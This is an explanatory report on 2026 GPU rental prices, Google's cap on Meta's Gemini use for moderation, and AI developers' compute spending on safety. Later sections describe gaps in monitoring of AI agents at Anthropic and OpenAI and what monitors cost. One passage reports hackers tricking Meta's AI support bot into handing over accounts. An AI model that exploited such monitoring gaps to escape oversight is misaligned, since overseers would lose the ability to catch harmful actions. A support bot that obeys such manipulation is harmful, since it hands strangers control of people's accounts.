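Worries about a surplus grew on November 24, when SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs that GPU rents were weakening more broadly. According to Parekh's (2026) summary of the evidence in *AI*, SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, and Anthropic would not renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering those H200s to others for early 2027 at about $5.

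The new price range for small clusters is roughly what Anthropic and Google pay in bulk, and it includes Google's $11.46. Small customers had been paying about $4 an hour extra, but that premium was gone by late November. Suppliers normally charge small customers somewhat more because they take more work per chip, so the small-cluster market had, if anything, become weaker than usual. SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX cut prices first because most of its leases are short and it will add many of Nvidia's next chips in 2027. SpaceX therefore has more reason than most suppliers to fill its older machines early, and others may not follow.

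The 50,000 returned H200s are a smaller loss to Anthropic's total capacity than they may appear. At $5 an hour, they would rent for about $180 million a month, or 6% of what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX from December. One would also expect a company with improving supply to replace old chips with newer ones. The asking price is more informative because it is 23% below Ornn's current rent for the H200, for chips that the customer can't use until next year, so SpaceX seems to expect H200 rents to keep falling. But $5 is still more than the same chip rented for in September.

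Anthropic may also be returning chips because they earn too little for their rent. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. A company that paid the market rent and sold at those prices would need each chip to produce 2.9 times as many tokens to keep rent at the same share of revenue. Better software and smaller models can provide some of that increase, but an old chip at a high rent is an obvious one to give up. Anthropic could therefore return chips even while its customers wanted more tokens than it could serve.

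Some smaller developers seem to have more servers than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say AI startups are quietly trying to rent out spare machines. A startup that committed to a fixed number of servers for several years, and then grew more slowly than it hoped, can recover some of the cost by subletting the spare ones. The income from subletting is the resale value in the newsvendor rule.

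But subletting can also be a response to high rents. A startup that locked in Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in the spring could have sublet them for $9.07 in late November, making about $3.6 million a month on every 1,000 GPUs. Some startups would sublet at that price even if they had a use for the chips. The brokers' accounts so far don't show whether subletters are asking for more or less than they pay, which is needed to tell the two cases apart.

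### Musk's reply

Earlier in November, Anthropic executives had told analysts that the SpaceX leases wouldn't continue past the middle of 2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back. A few days later, he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity. After the SemiAnalysis note, he added that Google had also expressed interest in renting more.

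In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk explained the price cut by saying that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, some of them by a lot. He added that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was still rising.

There is a good technical reason for such a split. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results many times a minute. They need fast links between them, so ten clusters of 1,000 GPUs in different cities can't easily replace one of 10,000. A model that only answers requests fits on a single rack or less, so companies can spread that work over many small clusters, which are also much easier for startups to sublet. More small clusters on the market can therefore lower rents for clusters of that size without helping anyone who wants to train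 a frontier model.

Gavin Baker, an early Nvidia investor, agrees about large clusters. He says in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) that companies looking for at least 1,024 connected GPUs still couldn't get enough in early December, even when they offered more than November's prices. He expects AI-assisted research to add to demand because it lets developers run more experiments.

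Both men profit if people believe that chips are scarce, and neither published rents for large clusters. Musk's account also fits poorly with SpaceX's offer of 50,000 H200s below the market price, since they form a single cluster ten times the size at which he says prices are falling. Prices may depend as much on the age of the chips as on the size of the cluster. His claim about Anthropic conflicts with what its executives told analysts, though both may be partly true. Anthropic could want to leave the expensive leases and still rent newer chips from SpaceX on better terms, and a company negotiating a price has reason to sound willing to leave.

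### Is the shortage ending?

The fall in rents shows that the shortage eased for small clusters in November, but not yet that it is ending. Renters were still paying a third more for a B200 than in early September, when chips were clearly scarce. In a healthy market, rents for a given chip should also fall every year as faster chips replace it, so the rise was unusual and some of the fall may be a return to normal.

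The argument for a surplus in 2027 rests mainly on supply. JPMorgan estimated in June that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects suppliers to send some of those chips to the United States instead. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said chip makers projected more chips than OpenAI expected to use.

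Chip shipments would grow by 43% in 2027, and computing power would grow more because later chips are faster. If the average new chip did twice as much work as in 2026 (an invented figure), the computing power shipped would rise about 2.9-fold. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which would be a 4.7-fold increase if sustained for a year. Its token volume probably grew even faster, since its tokens were getting cheaper. At that rate, demand would still grow faster than supply. But growth has been slowing, and if it fell to 30% a quarter, revenue would grow about 2.9-fold in a year and supply could roughly keep up. Whether there will be a surplus therefore depends largely on how quickly demand for AI is slowing, and one developer's sales are weak evidence for a forecast in either direction.

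Reports that cloud companies have sold out for 2027 are weaker evidence against a surplus than they seem, because customers who fear a shortage tend to reserve too much. If their own sales disappoint, those customers will try to sublet the excess capacity, mostly in small clusters and at short notice. Prices could then fall quickly, even if suppliers had no unsold chips the month before. The startups in The Information's report may be an early case of such subletting.

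A lack of financing could instead limit supply. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped financing companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centres. He competes with those companies, so he may be exaggerating. But a fall in rents would make lenders even more cautious, and some of the capacity now forecast for 2028 and later would never be built. In 2027, a surplus of older chips in small clusters alongside a continuing shortage of large new clusters seems more likely than a general glut.

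More evidence will come soon, when the tenants can start giving notice to end their leases. Google can do so from the beginning of January, and Anthropic can from January for one agreement and from March for the other. A tenant might leave because its own data centres are ready, which would be weak evidence about the rest of the market. If a tenant stays but gets a lower rent, SpaceX probably had no one else willing to pay the old rent.

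## What did Google's limit on Gemini do to Meta's safety work?

Google rented SpaceX's chips because it couldn't meet demand for Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was one of the customers it couldn't fully serve. Meta had been using Gemini to remove harmful posts and find scams, and Google's shortage could have weakened this platform safety work. According to news reports, the limit delayed some of Meta's AI projects, but it's much less clear whether more harmful content got through.

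### What the Financial Times reported

On June 28, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google had told Meta around March that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. The shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. It affected other Google customers less.

The Financial Times relied on three people it didn't name, according to *Google caps Meta's use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. Google and Meta declined to comment. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to its story in The Express Tribune, *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026).

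Meta also told staff to use tokens more efficiently. The Financial Times, quoted in Nusca's *Google* (2026), attributed this to both the limit, which was still in place in late June, and a wider effort to cut AI costs. The instruction is therefore weak evidence of how tight the limit was. It was still quite a change for Meta, which had spent the previous year pushing its staff to use AI as much as possible (Thubron, *Meta has been secretly relying on Google's AI for customer service*).

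Meta used Gemini for customer service, advertisers' chatbots and coding as well as for takedowns and scam detection, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots*. It had chosen Gemini because it outperformed Llama, Meta's own family of openly available models, and it used Anthropic's Claude for similar purposes. Meta's reliance on Gemini may have been new. In September 2025 a spokesperson said Meta was using Google's models only for benchmarking, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Denies Report It's Considering Google AI Models for Ad Business*, but the question was about advertising and the answer may not have covered moderation.

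Thubron's headline that Meta "got cut off" probably overstates what happened. Reuters reported that Google couldn't provide all the capacity Meta had sought to buy. Meta may have kept its existing capacity and failed to get more. In that case, its existing moderation would have continued and its new projects would have had to wait, which fits the reported delays. A cut in the capacity Meta was already using would have been much more dangerous for moderation, and the published accounts don't rule it out.

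### Where a language model fits into moderation

Large platforms first run posts through classifiers, which are small programs each trained to score content for one kind of violation. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, explains in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that classifiers determine whether a post stays up, comes down or goes to human review. They use little enough compute to run on every post, but they have trouble with satire and changing slang.

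A language model can take over much of the review stage. The platform sends it the post, some context and the written rule, and the model returns a decision or a score. The platform removes posts that score above one threshold, leaves up those below another, and sends the rest to human reviewers. Meta has also used language models to take posts that very probably break no rules out of the review queue, which leaves reviewers more time for the others, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

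On March 19, around the time of Google's warning, Meta announced a much larger role for these models. Meta (2026) said it would introduce them over the next few years and rely less on outside companies that supply moderators. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still decide the most serious matters, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

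By June, language models had taken over about half of the review tasks people used to do, and Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents the target as a share of staff and of nearly all content decisions, but *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026) describes it as nine out of ten tasks for certain content types. Both cite a Financial Times report from June 25. People familiar with the plans said they would save billions and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that this was the reason and said its language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

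Meta hasn't said which model produced these test results. If it was Gemini, they are weaker evidence for the in-house model that replaced it.

### What a cap does to the pipeline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifiers and users flag 100 million posts a day, of which 1 million are harmful. A strong model catches 90% of the harmful posts and misses 100,000. A weaker fallback model catches 70%. A cap then lets the platform run the strong model on only 60% of the flagged posts.

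If the platform chooses that 60% at random, the fallback model gets 400,000 harmful posts and catches 20 percentage points fewer of them, so the platform misses 80,000 more harmful posts each day. More generally, let *H* be the number of harmful posts, *c* the share of them that reaches the strong model, and *d* the difference between the two models' catch rates on the posts that don't. The number of extra misses is

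$$H(1-c)d$$

The platform can't change *H*, but it can raise *c* by sending the riskiest posts to the strong model. If the 60% of posts that the classifiers score highest contain 90% of the harmful ones, the fallback model gets only 100,000 harmful posts, and the extra misses fall from 80,000 to 20,000.

That may be too optimistic, because *d* can change when the platform sorts the posts. Harmful posts with low risk scores often use coded language or new slang, where a strong model helps most. If the fallback model does 50 points worse on these posts, the platform misses 50,000 more than before the cap. Sorting by risk would still be better than choosing at random unless the difference reached 80 points. A platform can do better still by running the fallback model on everything and using the strong model for posts the fallback scores close to the threshold, since those decisions are the most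 likely to change.

The alternatives to a fallback model are mostly worse:

| What happens to the 40% of posts above the cap | Extra harmful posts missed per day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback model, posts chosen at random | 80,000 | More harm gets through |
| Fallback model, lowest-risk posts | 20,000 | Depends on good risk scores |
| No check, posts chosen at random | 360,000 | Much more harm gets through |
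| No check, lowest-risk posts | 90,000 | Some kinds of harm may go entirely unchecked |
| Human review | about 33,000 | About 48,000 reviewers |
| Queue for the strong model | None, if it ever catches up | Backlog grows by 40 million posts a day |

Checking only the riskiest posts does about as well here as running a fallback model on a random 40%. A platform with good risk scores therefore still has a useful option if it has no second model.

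A queue works if the shortage lasts only a few hours a day, because the strong model can catch up at night. Under a constant cap, the backlog in the example reaches 280 million posts after a week, nearly five days of work for the strong model. Harmful posts also stay up while they wait, unless the platform hides every waiting post, including the harmless ones.

The human review figure assumes 30 seconds per post and seven hours of reviewing a day. It also uses Meta's claim that language models find 10% more violations than people, which would put people's catch rate at about 82%. No platform could find 48,000 extra reviewers quickly. A thousand reviewers could handle 840,000 posts a day, or 2% of the overflow, which would still help if they reviewed the posts with the most viewers.

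Meta was cutting this human reserve at the time. Heise online reports that the first job losses would be at contractors whose contracts Meta doesn't renew. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that in February Meta ended a contract that employed more than 1,000 Kenyan data labelers. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta also dropped a second wave of layoffs among its own staff after its AI agents underdelivered. Those layoffs would have covered staff in general, and cancelling them wouldn't bring back outside moderators.

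A cap on Meta's use of Gemini also doesn't have to limit moderation. If each flagged post in the example takes 2,000 tokens, including the text of the rule, moderation uses 6 trillion tokens a month. Meta's employees used 60 trillion in one month. The comparison is rough, because much of the employees' use was probably cached history and not all of it went to Gemini. But it suggests that Meta could have protected moderation by asking programmers to use less. Its instruction to staff is consistent with that, though the press accounts don't say how Meta divided its capacity.

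### Moving the work to Muse Spark

Meta also had a new model of its own, Muse Spark, which it had launched by mid-April, when Gartner's *First Take* (2026) described it as a turn from open Llama models to proprietary ones. According to Peers, in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*, The New York Times had reported the month before that Meta was holding back its new models because they fell short of rivals'. So when Google told Meta about the shortage, Meta's best in-house alternative was probably either Llama, which it had already passed over, or a model it didn't yet think was ready.

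By late June, Meta had told staff to switch moderation and support work from Gemini to Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) concludes that the limit sped up a move Meta was already making. This is plausible, but it is the outlet's inference. The Financial Times gave Meta's motive as reducing its reliance on outside models. Meta would have had good reasons to switch even with unlimited Gemini, since it had spent billions on its own models and could stop paying a competitor.

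Replacing one model with another in a moderation system takes much longer than changing the address to which the software sends requests. Engineers have to reset the thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. Small error rates matter a lot because nearly all flagged posts are harmless. In the example, suppose 91% of the strong model's removals are correct, which is about the rate Meta reports for enforcement on Facebook. The model removes 900,000 harmful posts a day and about 89,000 harmless ones, or 0.09% of the harmless posts it sees. If a new model wrongly removes 0.3% of them at the same threshold, it removes 297,000 harmless posts a day, and only 75% of its removals are correct. Raising the threshold would reduce these mistakes, but the model would miss more harmful posts.

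Meta also has to measure the new model's catch rate separately for each language and type of violation, because a good average can hide a bad result in one of them. With *n* harmful posts in the test set and a true catch rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}$$

With 100 harmful posts, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 85%. With 1,000, it is about 2 points. But only 1% of flagged posts in the example are harmful, so finding 1,000 of them in a random sample means labelling 100,000 posts. Doing this for the roughly 80 languages that Meta's older systems covered would mean labelling 8 million posts for a single type of violation, which would take about 67,000 hours at 30 seconds each. Testers can save most of this time and still learn which model is better by labelling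 only the posts on which the old and new models disagree, but they won't find the harmful posts that both models miss.

Meta's own rules require much of this checking. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises tests in several phases, comparison with its most experienced reviewers, accuracy benchmarks for every model and continued monitoring after launch. A model may make real decisions only after it has consistently done better than the existing methods. (The Bloomberg story in The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes this as something the systems had already achieved, but Meta's announcement makes it a condition for using them.)

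It's hard to tell how well Meta kept to these rules when it switched to Muse Spark. The instruction to staff came within about three months of the model's launch, though Meta could have started testing earlier. Employees complained that the company was introducing AI moderation too fast, with too little oversight and too few measures of performance, and one insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts. Meta rejected the criticism. If the Gemini limit hurried the switch, it may have contributed to these problems, but the employees were complaining about the whole move to AI moderation and didn't mention a shortage. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board calls for independent oversight and regular audits of how such models perform in practice.

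Muse Spark protects Meta from another company's limits, but Meta still needs chips to run it. Meta now has to divide those chips among moderation, its other products and its research.

### Did more harmful content get through?

The Reuters and Bloomberg stories link Gemini to moderation and the limit to delayed projects, but neither says that the delayed projects were safety projects or that moderation got worse. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI incidents, reviewed the June reports about Meta replacing moderators in *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). It classed the matter as a hazard rather than an incident because the reports described no actual harm.

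Hutchinson reports that hackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts in the same period by tricking Meta's AI support bot. Customer service was one of Meta's reported uses of Gemini, but Hutchinson attributes the breach to the trick, which would presumably have worked regardless of how much computing capacity was available.

Meta publishes figures that cover the first months of the limit. The main one is prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) finds that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, a drop Meta credits to language models. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, and by the same amount on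 Instagram. Meta attributes the rise to "real world events".

A weaker filter could also have caused that rise. Facebook's figure for violent content was 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025 and fell at the end of that year because Meta adjusted its detection technology, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). So changes in detection can move the figure by about as much as it rose in 2026. But a general loss of moderation capacity should have made several categories worse, and most of them hardly changed. Wars and attacks also produce more violent footage, so Meta's explanation is more likely.

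The figures are too coarse to rule out smaller effects. In late 2025, better training for the people who label samples raised the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta has since started using AI to help measure prevalence, which makes comparisons over time even harder. The report's main findings also don't include the prevalence of scams, one of the two safety uses of Gemini that the Financial Times named.

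If the limit harmed Meta's users, the most likely cause is delay. Suppose people were still reviewing all 100 million flagged posts in the example because Meta couldn't get enough Gemini to replace them. If language models find 10% more violations, as Meta claims, each day of delay would leave up about 82,000 harmful posts that the strong model would have caught, slightly more than the daily loss from the random cap. This estimate depends on Meta's own tests being right, and the real delay may have affected only coding or advertising. The harm would also be very hard to see from outside, because the prevalence of harmful posts would stay level when it could have fallen.

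## How much computing power do AI developers keep for their own safety work?

No major AI developer appears to have published the share of its computing power that goes to model safety, which covers the testing, monitoring and research intended to keep a model from causing harm. OpenAI promised a share in 2023 but never made clear how it would calculate it. Better figures exist for how much computing power individual safeguards use.

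### What safety work competes with

A developer divides its chips among at least six uses:

| Use | What determines how much it needs | What happens if it has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Size of the model and its training data | The next model comes later |
| Experiments | How many ideas researchers try | Research slows down |
| Serving customers | Customers' requests | The developer loses sales |
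| Safety research | Number and size of the experiments | Results may come after the model they were meant for |
| Pre-release testing | Number of tests and repeated runs | The release slips, or goes ahead with fewer tests |
| Monitoring | Number of tokens the models read and write | Harmful behaviour goes unnoticed for longer |

Pre-release testing probably needs very little computing power. Suppose a developer tests a new model with 10,000 agent runs, each as long as the average request in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, about 1.4 million tokens. The test would use 14 billion tokens, slightly less than the 15 billion that OpenAI's API alone was processing every minute by the end of March 2026. If every run were a hundred times longer, the test would use as many tokens as about an hour and a half of that traffic.

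Monitoring is different because the computing power it needs grows with use. A developer whose customers and agents use ten times as many tokens needs ten times as much computing power to keep the same monitoring coverage, unless it finds a more efficient way to monitor.

The computing power used for safety research is the hardest to measure. An experiment that only asks a finished model questions needs little computing power, but one that trains a large model can need as much as any other training experiment. It's also unclear what counts as safety research. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, so a developer could classify the same training run as safety work or product work.

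### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team less than a year later, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" capacity, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team of about 25 still published research, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but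 one source said the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but another said the team had had it from the beginning. If the five are right, office politics was part of the cause, since the team had lost Sutskever, the only person with enough influence to argue for its share.

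The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The phrase "secured to date" could also include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

Fixing the promise to the computing power of July 2023 made it much smaller over time. Suppose OpenAI's computing power has since grown 3.4-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world. The table shows what the promise would then amount to as a share of OpenAI's total:

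| Reading of the promise | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount in every year | 20% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount in every year | 5% | 1.5% | 0.13% |

So even if OpenAI had fully kept the more generous version of its promise, it would have needed only about one chip in 200 by the summer of 2026. Many people probably understood the promise as 20% of each year's computing power, which would have required far more.

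A later New Yorker investigation, cited by Tech Brew, found that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That would fit the promise if OpenAI meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, which runs until July 2027. OpenAI could in theory still catch up, but the team no longer exists. The announcement also said that many teams would contribute to the problem, so OpenAI could count other teams' work. US senators later asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise, but it still hasn't made clear how it counts the 20%.

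OpenAI has since described its safety work differently. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would emphasize testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. According to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is much vaguer than a percentage of its computing power.

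OpenAI also gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI argued that developers are uniquely placed to do the alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. The size of the grant supports that argument, because outside grants on this scale can't replace even 1% of a large developer's own chips. At $3 an hour per GPU, $7.5 million would rent about 285 H100s for a year if all of it went on computing power. On Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.4 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1% of that would be 12,000 to 24,000.

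### What developers disclose now

The clearest public split of a developer's computing spending is still Anthropic's for the first half of 2026, with $9.7 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers. The published figures don't list safety work separately. Safety research is presumably counted under research, and checks on customers' requests may be counted under serving customers. One percent of the total would be $121 million for the half-year.

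There is also no known figure for how much of Anthropic's future spending on compute is for safety, though its October filing puts the total at up to $567 billion (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty doesn't set a minimum amount of computing power for any of the three.

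Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company's record without giving such a figure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's "massive" use of its own computing power to speed up AI research. Amodei called this ordinary business and listed safety measures that had been commercially costly, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons and the delay of the company's Mythos model.

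Both could be right, since a developer can lose a lot of sales because of a safeguard and still spend far more computing power on making its models more capable. In commentary on the share-sale filing, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors. If that's true, the filing may understate what Anthropic spends on safety.

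### What a safeguard costs

A developer that checks its model's answers needs chips for the checks as well as for the answers. Let *f* be the computing cost of the checks as a fraction of the cost of the answers. If all the chips are busy, adding the checks reduces the number of tokens the developer can serve to

$$\frac{1}{1+f}$$

of what it was. It therefore loses *f*/(1 + *f*) of its sales volume. A 10% overhead costs about 9% of sales volume.

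Anthropic has published overheads for its safety classifiers, which check what users ask and what Claude answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives an estimated overhead of 23.7%, based on token prices rather than measured chip time and assuming an efficient setup. At that overhead, a developer with no spare chips would lose 19% of its sales volume.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) puts the next version's computing overhead at 3.5% of the previous system's overhead, not 3.5% of the compute used to run Claude. If the previous system still added 23.7% to that compute, the new one would add only about 0.8%.

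Most of the saving probably comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap check covers every exchange, and a more expensive model looks again only at some of them. If the cheap check costs *p*, the expensive one costs *s*, and a share *q* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the total overhead is

$$f = p + qs$$

With invented values of *p* = 0.1% and *q* = 3%, and with *s* = 23.7%, the overhead is 0.8%. Every exchange still gets at least one check, so the lower overhead doesn't have to reduce coverage.

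Developers also lose sales when classifiers block harmless requests. The 2025 version raised the share of requests Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 version refuses 0.05% of requests. Both figures are much smaller than a 19% loss of capacity.

Monitoring AI agents can cost much more. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that developers often build their monitors from internal models, and that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside the companies. Such a monitor may cost as much per token as the agent it monitors.

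The cost of monitoring an agent depends mostly on how often the monitor re-reads the agent's history. In Zhu and colleagues' records, the median model call re-read about 119,000 tokens, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. If all the old tokens come from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, and writing a token costs five times as much as reading a new one, the call costs as much as reading about 13,800 new tokens. A monitor of the same size that reads everything once reads 1,089 new tokens per call, which adds 8% to the cost. If it instead reviews the whole history after every call, it also re-reads the cached tokens, and the overhead rises to 94%.

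| Safeguard | Overhead | Sales volume lost when chips are full |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, 2026 version | about 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Monitor that reads each token once | 8% | 7% |
| Classifiers, 2025 version | 23.7% | 19% |
| Monitor that reviews the full history after every call | 94% | 48% |

The monitor figures are rough. Using a model that needs a fifth as much computing power would lower them to about 2% and 19%. A developer can also use a monitor that needs little computing power to check everything, and a more demanding one to check whatever looks suspicious.

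### The price of a safeguard in a shortage

A safeguard costs as much as the extra chips it needs, unless the developer can't get more chips and has to give up something else, such as sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly seven dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving tokens. At that ratio, chips that cost $100 million could bring in about $680 million. If the developer couldn't get more chips, a safeguard that added 10% to the computing needed would reduce that revenue by about $62 million. If it could rent 10% more chips at the same price, it would keep all its sales by paying $10 million, so the shortage makes the safeguard about six times as expensive.

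That is close to the worst case. Even at double the normal rent, the extra chips would cost only $20 million, so the developer should rent them if it can find any. It could also take the chips from research. For Anthropic, a 10% overhead on serving would have come to $240 million in that half-year, or 2.5% of its research computing. If the lost tokens would have gone to flat-fee subscribers, the developer would lose little revenue at first.

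The time of day matters too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action beforehand. A blocking check has to run while the customer or agent is waiting, so at busy times it competes with customers for the same chips. Monitoring after the fact can wait until night, when the developer may have spare chips. Waiting costs almost nothing in lost sales, but no one learns about a problem until hours after it happened.

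A safeguard can also bring in money. If a developer wouldn't release a model without one, the right baseline for measuring the safeguard's effect on revenue is no sales of that model.

### How much do developers monitor?

The easiest way for a developer to reduce the compute it uses for monitoring is to monitor less of its traffic. If monitoring all traffic adds 10% to the compute needed to serve it, monitoring only half would let a developer with no spare chips serve about 5% more tokens. Customers wouldn't notice the cut, so it would be much harder to detect from outside than a lower usage limit.

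Monitoring coverage is incomplete. According to Anthropic's August risk report, roughly half of the tokens from its agents passed through the main monitor at some point, and researchers reviewed about 50 agent sessions a week by hand. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of this risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence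 suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". For the review, they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions. The review is therefore decent evidence that coverage had gaps, but not of their size. It also suggests that gaps will matter more as models improve, because limited capability won't keep the risk low forever.

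METR also estimated that, as of July 21, 75% to 94% of one large stream of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was supposed to reach a monitor, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). The estimate has substantial uncertainty in both directions, and OpenAI was already expanding the monitoring system at the time. Some of this traffic may not have reached a monitor because of errors, bugs or "load shedding", which means dropping some requests so that an overloaded system can keep up with the rest.

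Of the explanations in these accounts, load shedding (dropping requests when a system is overloaded) is the closest to a lack of computing power, and METR mentioned it only as a possibility. METR also saw information suggesting that the monitor had errors on less than 0.2% of requests. If dropped requests count as errors, overload can't have caused the monitor to miss many requests.

Nobody has publicly attributed the monitoring gaps at either company to a shortage of chips. The gaps could just as well exist because nobody had connected new tools to the monitor, or because engineers hadn't had time to extend it. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to accept low coverage, but so far there's no evidence that any developer has cut monitoring because of one.

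### Does a shortage help or hurt safety?

The main worry is that safety research earns nothing, so developers will give it fewer chips when every chip could serve a paying customer. The Superalignment team's experience supports this. Its budget was reviewed every quarter, and its managers could refuse requests for more without breaking any clear rule. But this experience dates from 2023 and 2024, and there are no comparable accounts from 2026. OpenAI canceled Sora in 2026 partly to free chips, which shows that it will give up a whole product when it has to. The cancellation may also have reduced the pressure on safety teams to give up their chips.

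A developer wouldn't gain much by taking chips from safety research if the share is as small as the New Yorker's figure. If 1% of a developer's computing power went to safety research and 40% to serving customers, ending all the safety research would increase the capacity for customers by only 2.5%. A fixed share also provides more computing power each year as the developer's total grows. These are good reasons to expect safety research to survive a shortage, but they also applied to OpenAI in 2024, and managers there still turned down the requests.

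Some people would welcome a shortage because it could slow the development of dangerous models. R&D World reports that Anthropic thinks the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. A shortage is a poor substitute for that option because nobody can decide when it starts or ends, and because it slows the developers with the fewest chips, who may not be the least careful.

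It also isn't clear that the 2026 shortage slowed training much. Google gave chips to its frontier research first and let cloud customers wait. Anthropic spent four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers, even while limiting its subscribers' usage. If developers protect training, the shortage mostly affects sales.

Even when a shortage does slow training, it helps safety research only if it doesn't slow that just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model needs 12 units of computing power. The developer normally spends one unit a month on training it and 0.02 units a month on safety research. A shortage then cuts training to 0.75 units a month, so the model takes 16 months instead of 12:

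| Safety research budget | Units per month | Units before the new model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Shortage, budget protected | 0.02 | 0.32 |
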